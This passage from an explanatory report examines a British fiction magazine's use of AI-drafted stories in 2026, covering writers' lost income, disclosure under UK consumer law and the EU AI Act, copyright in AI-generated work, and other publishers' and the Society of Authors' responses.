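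People chose whether to answer all these surveys, which may have skewed the results. In the Cambridge survey, 39% of the novelists who answered reported losing income to AI. If novelists who had lost income were three times as likely to take part as those who hadn't, the true share would be about 18%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and if it is close to one, 39% is about right.

People may also be wrong about why they earn less. A novelist whose sales fall may not know whether the cause is AI, a weak book or a publisher that spent less on marketing. The *Fiction Feast* contributors have better evidence than most, because Bauer has admitted that AI drafted some of the magazine's stories. But even they can't be certain that they lost sales because of AI, since Bauer might have paused commissions anyway and filled the pages with reprints.

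One group of British writers reported higher rates despite using AI heavily. ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026* (2026) questioned 573 commercial writers in February and found that 74% used generative AI. Their median freelance day rate was £440, up 10% in two years. Copywriters as a whole may not have been earning more, since a higher day rate can go with fewer days of work, and people who had left the trade would probably not have answered. ProCopywriters found that clients were paying more for strategy, but womag writers have no similar service to sell to a magazine that no longer wants their stories.

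## Disclosure, copyright and other publishers' choices, July to December 2026

By early December 2026, no public report had been found of how Bauer's trial continued after July, so it is unknown how many stories in the August and later issues carried the team byline, or whether the magazine has started buying from freelance writers again. No sales figures from before or after the change have been found either. Bauer's last known comment is the statement Press Gazette published on 13 July.

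The situation may still have changed, since news of a reopening could have gone to the closed list by private email. Anyone with the December issue could count how many stories the team was producing by then, but the byline alone wouldn't show which of them began as AI drafts.

### What the magazine told its buyers

The byline "The Fiction Feast Team" doesn't mention AI. Brooker doesn't mention a notice about AI elsewhere in the July issue, but she doesn't say she looked for one, so the contents page or an editor's letter may have included one. If there was no notice, readers could learn about the AI drafts only from outside the magazine. Few of them are likely to follow Press Gazette or Collins's blog, so most of them probably never found out.

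Bauer says staff supplied the ideas and edited the drafts, which would make the byline partly true. Readers had never had a guarantee that a byline named the real author, because Bauer's all-rights contracts allowed it to change the name on a story. But a reader who sees an invented name still assumes that a person wrote the words, and most would assume the same of a "team".

Some readers want to be told when publishers use AI. In the 2024 discussion on Womagwriter, one commenter described feeling a connection with an author who puts an emotion into exactly the right words. They didn't want to spend time on something artificial, and hoped publishers would have to be "upfront" about AI so that readers could choose.

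The sales copy for the magazine suggested human authors. The blurb on Readly promised stories "written by readers like you". It was online in December 2025, before the first known AI drafts. If it stayed up unchanged, it was wrong about nine of the 29 stories in July, even if the magazine's staff drafted them without AI, because staff are not readers. The retailer Mags Direct promised content "written with warmth and wit", which is too vague to be judged true or false.

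### Consumer law and the press code

Britain has no general law that makes publishers label AI-written text. The closest law is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair commercial practices replaced older ones in April 2025. A trader can break these rules by leaving out material information, meaning what the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The omission must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a magazine or renewing a subscription.

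A reader complaining about *Fiction Feast* could argue that it mainly sells fiction, so who wrote the stories is one of the magazine's main characteristics. Bauer could reply that people buy it for an enjoyable read and rarely check who wrote each story. It could also cite the labelling experiment by Todasco and Cesare, who found no clear difference in ratings but didn't test whether people would pay.

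The legal test is based on a typical buyer, so showing that some readers would not have bought the magazine isn't enough. But when a product is aimed at a particular group, the test uses the average member of that group. Regular readers of women's magazine fiction might care more about authorship than the general public does. A survey of them would be the best evidence, but nobody has published one.

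Somebody who paid £14.99 for six issues in the spring did so before Bauer had told anyone about AI, and possibly before it had decided to use AI. The omission could therefore affect only that subscriber's decision to cancel or renew.

A complaint about the Readly blurb would be simpler, because the same Act bans false statements that are likely to change a buyer's decision. The reader would need to show that the blurb was still in use after the AI stories appeared, and that Bauer was responsible for it.

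The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce these rules itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but it would probably not prioritise a £3.50 magazine. A complaint about the missing label is arguable, but it looks unlikely to succeed without better evidence about what readers want.

Bauer's British magazines also belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which regulates most of the British press. Under its Editors' Code, publications must take care not to print inaccurate or misleading information. A fictional plot is not information in this sense, but the rule might apply to the byline, which is a factual claim about who produced the story. A complainant would have to show that "The Fiction Feast Team" was significantly misleading even though staff had worked on the story. The Code in force in 2025 had no clause on labelling AI text. The usual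 remedy for inaccuracy is a printed correction.

### The EU's rule on AI text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires organisations that publish AI-generated text to disclose this, but only if the text's purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

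The July issue came out before August, and Britain is outside the EU. The Act can still apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI systems' output, so later issues sold in Dublin might fall within its territorial scope. But a short story about a dinner that goes wrong doesn't inform the public about a matter of public interest. Even if it did, Bauer could rely on the exception by pointing to its editors' role.

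The exception is lenient because it doesn't set a minimum amount of rewriting. A publisher might qualify if an editor reads an AI draft carefully and approves it unchanged.

Another part of Article 50 requires the companies that make AI systems, including language models, to mark their output in a way that software can detect. A hidden mark in a digital file would be little use to someone reading the story on paper.

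So these rules protect readers of fiction much less than readers of news. Bauer itself makes a similar distinction between fiction and journalism. There is no evidence that it chose fiction for its trial because the rules were looser.

### Who owns an AI-drafted story

British copyright law is unusual in protecting works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who makes "the arrangements necessary" for the creation of a computer-generated story as its author. The Act calls a work computer-generated only if it has no human author.

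Whether that description fits the July stories depends on how much the editors did. An editor who planned the scenes and twist in detail and then rewrote much of the draft would be an ordinary human author, at least of the parts that reflect their own creative choices. An editor who typed a one-line idea and corrected the punctuation probably would not be, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Section 9(3) would then determine who counts as the author.

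The legal author could be the editor who wrote the prompt, Bauer, which organised and paid for the work, or the company that made the language model. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a computer game, the High Court treated the person who had designed and programmed the game, rather than the player, as the author of the images on the screen. But a prompt for a story can contain far more creative direction than a player's moves, and AI companies' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

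Bauer very probably owns any copyright there is, even if the author is an editor on its payroll, because employers normally own what their staff write as part of their jobs. How long the copyright lasts depends on whether the story is computer-generated or human-written. Copyright in a computer-generated story made in 2026 runs until the end of 2076, while copyright in a human-written one lasts for 70 years after the author's death. If the editor died in 2071, Bauer would own the story until the end of 2141.

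A purely AI-written story may also have no copyright at all. The Act protects literary works only if they are original, and British courts now take "original" to mean the author's own intellectual creation. A text without a human author seems unlikely to meet that standard. If it can't, section 9(3) names an author for something the law doesn't protect, and a rival magazine could reprint the story without paying.

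The government raised this problem in a consultation that opened in December 2024, and said it would prefer to abolish the special protection unless someone showed it was useful. But in March 2026 it decided not to change copyright law for the time being, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), so section 9(3) was still in force that spring.

Ownership may matter more to the magazine's finances than the exact length of the copyright. In-house stories are free of the limits on rights that *Fiction Feast* has accepted since 2022, so Bauer can reprint them, sell them to magazines abroad or collect them in a book without asking or paying a freelance writer. It would have the same freedom with stories its staff wrote unaided, but AI makes in-house stories much quicker to draft.

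### Contributors' old stories as material for AI

There is no evidence that Bauer put contributors' stories into a language model. Its legal right to do so depends on when and how it bought each story.

Pasting a story into a prompt or adding it to a set of training texts makes a copy of it, and copyright controls copying. A magazine that owns the copyright can therefore do either without the writer's permission, or license an AI company to do it. Bauer owns the copyright in a freelance story only if the writer transferred it in a signed document. The all-rights contracts that Bauer used from 2020 to 2022 were meant to give it everything, but whether they did depends on the exact wording. If a contract signed before ChatGPT existed only licensed a list of uses, it may not have covered use with AI.

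Bauer had much narrower permission to use stories for which it had bought first British serial rights, and a 1998 case suggests that a court wouldn't broaden it. Robin Ray, a broadcaster, had catalogued recordings for the radio station Classic FM, which then wanted to license the catalogue to stations abroad. The High Court held that a client gets only the rights it needs for the purpose both sides had in mind, which in this case was broadcasting in Britain. By the same reasoning, a magazine that bought a story to print it once has not bought the right to train software on it.

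| Type of story | Who probably owns the copyright | Would Bauer need the writer's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Bought for first British serial rights, before the 2020 change | The writer | Yes |
| Bought on an all-rights contract, 2020 to 2022 | Bauer, if the writer signed a transfer | No |
| Bought since the 2022 change | The writer | Depends on what reuse the contract allows |
| Submitted but never bought | The writer | Yes |
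| Written by staff | Bauer | No |

A contract that lets a publisher republish a story doesn't obviously let it use the story as an example for an AI system that will write new ones. *The People's Friend* buys stories on what the crime writer Liz Filleul, in a guest post on Womagwriter, calls a shared-rights agreement. DC Thomson briefly reissued three of her stories as ebooks in 2024, and she then included them in a collection that an Australian publisher accepted in January 2026. Filleul and DC Thomson evidently both understood the agreement to cover ebooks and books.

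Writers have little else to rely on. British law gives authors the right to be named and to object if somebody distorts their work, but neither right applies when a magazine publishes something written for it. Copyright doesn't protect a writer's style or a broad premise. A writer who still owned the copyright in a story could sue if an AI story copied its sentences or closely followed its detailed sequence of events.

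Collins's complaint was about a different kind of use, by the companies that train language models. British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research. But the best-known models come from companies abroad, and British copyright law doesn't cover copying done in another country. In November 2025 the High Court ruled, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. A magazine that uses a foreign model would probably rely on similar reasoning, though a higher court could disagree.

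The government had wanted to make such training easier. It preferred to let AI companies train on copyright works unless the owner opted out, as Lewis Silkin's *Opt-out cop-out* (2026) explains. Creative workers, including Elton John and Dua Lipa, objected strongly. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the two Houses of Parliament passed a bill back and forth over the issue until ministers agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. By then more than 11,500 people and organisations had responded to the consultation, and Kingsley Napley describes broad support among the creative industries for licences based on consent. The government dropped its preference for the opt-out but didn't replace it with a licensing law.

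Either system would have left out some womag writers, because only the owner of a story can opt out or grant a licence. Bauer would normally own the stories it bought on all-rights contracts, and it could keep the licence fee unless the contract said otherwise. Such fees may be another example of the lost income that Galton warned about in 2020.

Publishers wanted the government to go further. In Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Gov't Says AI Training Opt-Out Is Out, Industry Says Threat Remains*, Conway, a publishing representative, warned that an exception for science and research could do even more damage than the original plan. Conway welcomed the government's interest in labelling AI material, but was concerned there with online bookselling, not magazines.

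### Magazines that refuse AI fiction

Other publishers have gone in the opposite direction from Bauer. The American magazine *Current Affairs* announced a ban in *Why We're Banning AI*, which committed the magazine to "remaining handmade" and urged readers to make sure every publication they support does the same. This makes human work part of what the magazine sells, as one of Collins's commenters had suggested in 2024. *Current Affairs* is mainly about politics and culture, so its readers may respond to this promise for political reasons that wouldn't matter to a buyer of *Fiction Feast*.

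A ban is harder to enforce when a publisher buys from strangers. In a July 2026 post called "Honey, We Bought an AI Story", Bona Books, a small publisher of anthologies, described how it had unknowingly bought AI-generated fiction. Swan Tower's *Fast Fiction and Avoiding AI* quotes parts of that account. In one of the stories, a woman builds a machine out of scrap metal to destroy her colonial oppressors. It was just what the editors had asked for, and they loved it. When they looked more closely, they found that the heroine had no inner life, the invented world was inconsistent and important moments passed too quickly. The supposed author's revisions had fixed none of these problems.

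Bona Books found out before the story was printed, according to Crosshatches' *Between Vacations* (2026), a newsletter whose writer thought it was right to go public. Bauer's position was different because nobody had deceived it about the drafts. But in both cases, editors who liked an idea had to judge the story built on it. The Bona Books editors had missed weak construction because the premise was good, and Bauer's staff would be at least as likely to miss it if the premise was their own.

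Swan Tower also doubts that editing solves the problem. According to the post, freelancers hired to clean up AI text for companies often find it more work than writing from scratch, and people who don't write fiction are unlikely to be good at repairing it. The claim about freelancers is hearsay and concerns business writing, and some magazine editors do write fiction. But if repairing AI short stories also takes more work than writing them, Bauer would have to choose between saving its editors' time and fixing the drafts properly.

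Flame Tree, a publisher of story collections, tries to exclude AI by contract. Wells (2026), in *Statement from the Publisher re AI and Short Story authorship*, says its licences oblige all parties, including the publisher, not to use it. A similar clause would have given *Fiction Feast* contributors a promise about their own stories, but it wouldn't have stopped Bauer from using AI for other stories unless it covered the whole magazine. Flame Tree's clause may not have kept AI out either. Wells was announcing an investigation into suspected fraud and AI use in some of its recent collections, and said the publisher has to trust the authors who sign.

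Policing authors more strictly also risks false accusations. Translunar Travelers Lounge's *TTL's Statement on AI-Generated Stories* (2026) warns that these are more likely to fall on translated stories, first-time authors and people whose first language isn't English. The magazine promised to try to catch more AI stories before publication and admitted that it would make mistakes.

The Society of Authors has tried labelling human work instead. Its Human Authored scheme lets writers register a book for free and put a label on the back cover, according to the Australian Society of Authors. The British society said it acted because the government had done nothing to make technology companies label AI output. Collins could use the label on a collection of her stories, but the scheme doesn't cover individual stories in a magazine.

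The American journal *Dædalus* included an AI-generated story, with an invented author and a generated biography, in its autumn 2026 issue on AI in literature. The guest editors explained the experiment in their introduction. "But generation is not imagination," they wrote. Their openness didn't win over D'Ammassa (2026), whose review, *Galaxy-brain ass-backward literary quackery*, was harsh. A journal can treat one story as a curiosity, but a magazine that relied on AI drafts every month would have to put the same notice on much of its contents.

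### The Society of Authors and the AI charter

The Society of Authors also helped to draw up standards for companies that use generative AI, but withdrew from them a week after their launch. Its *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) invited publishers, agents, producers, prize bodies and trade associations to sign a voluntary pledge based on principles from UNESCO. The charter acknowledged, but did not claim to solve, serious objections to the technology, including the use of creative work without permission or payment and the risk that AI would displace creators.

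Davis announced the charter on behalf of the Society of Authors on 14 October and called it a "small step" (*Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*, 2026). The next day the society's chief executive, Anna Ganley, argued for standards across the whole publishing industry (*CEO Blog*, 2026). Members objected, and the society withdrew from the charter even after Ganley had tried to clarify its position (The Bookseller, *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*, 2026).

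Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools, reported in *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026) that one complaint was that the society had not consulted its members. There may also have been complaints about the charter's wording. In its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026), the Society of Authors asked members whether such a pledge had any value in principle, and gave dropping the word "ethical" from the title as an example of a possible change.

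The dispute matters to womag writers because Bauer is the kind of company the charter was written for. A code that conditionally accepts AI-drafted fiction could lead publishers to label it for readers and warn contributors earlier, but it wouldn't restore the commissions. Writers who refuse to negotiate such a code avoid appearing to approve of AI fiction, but they give up a chance to influence publishers that will use it anyway. A voluntary pledge also wouldn't have bound a publisher that chose not to sign.

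In its notice of 21 October, *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (Davis, 2026), the society said it was withdrawing to allow time to listen to members' concerns. It planned to discuss its next steps at its annual general meeting on 19 November.
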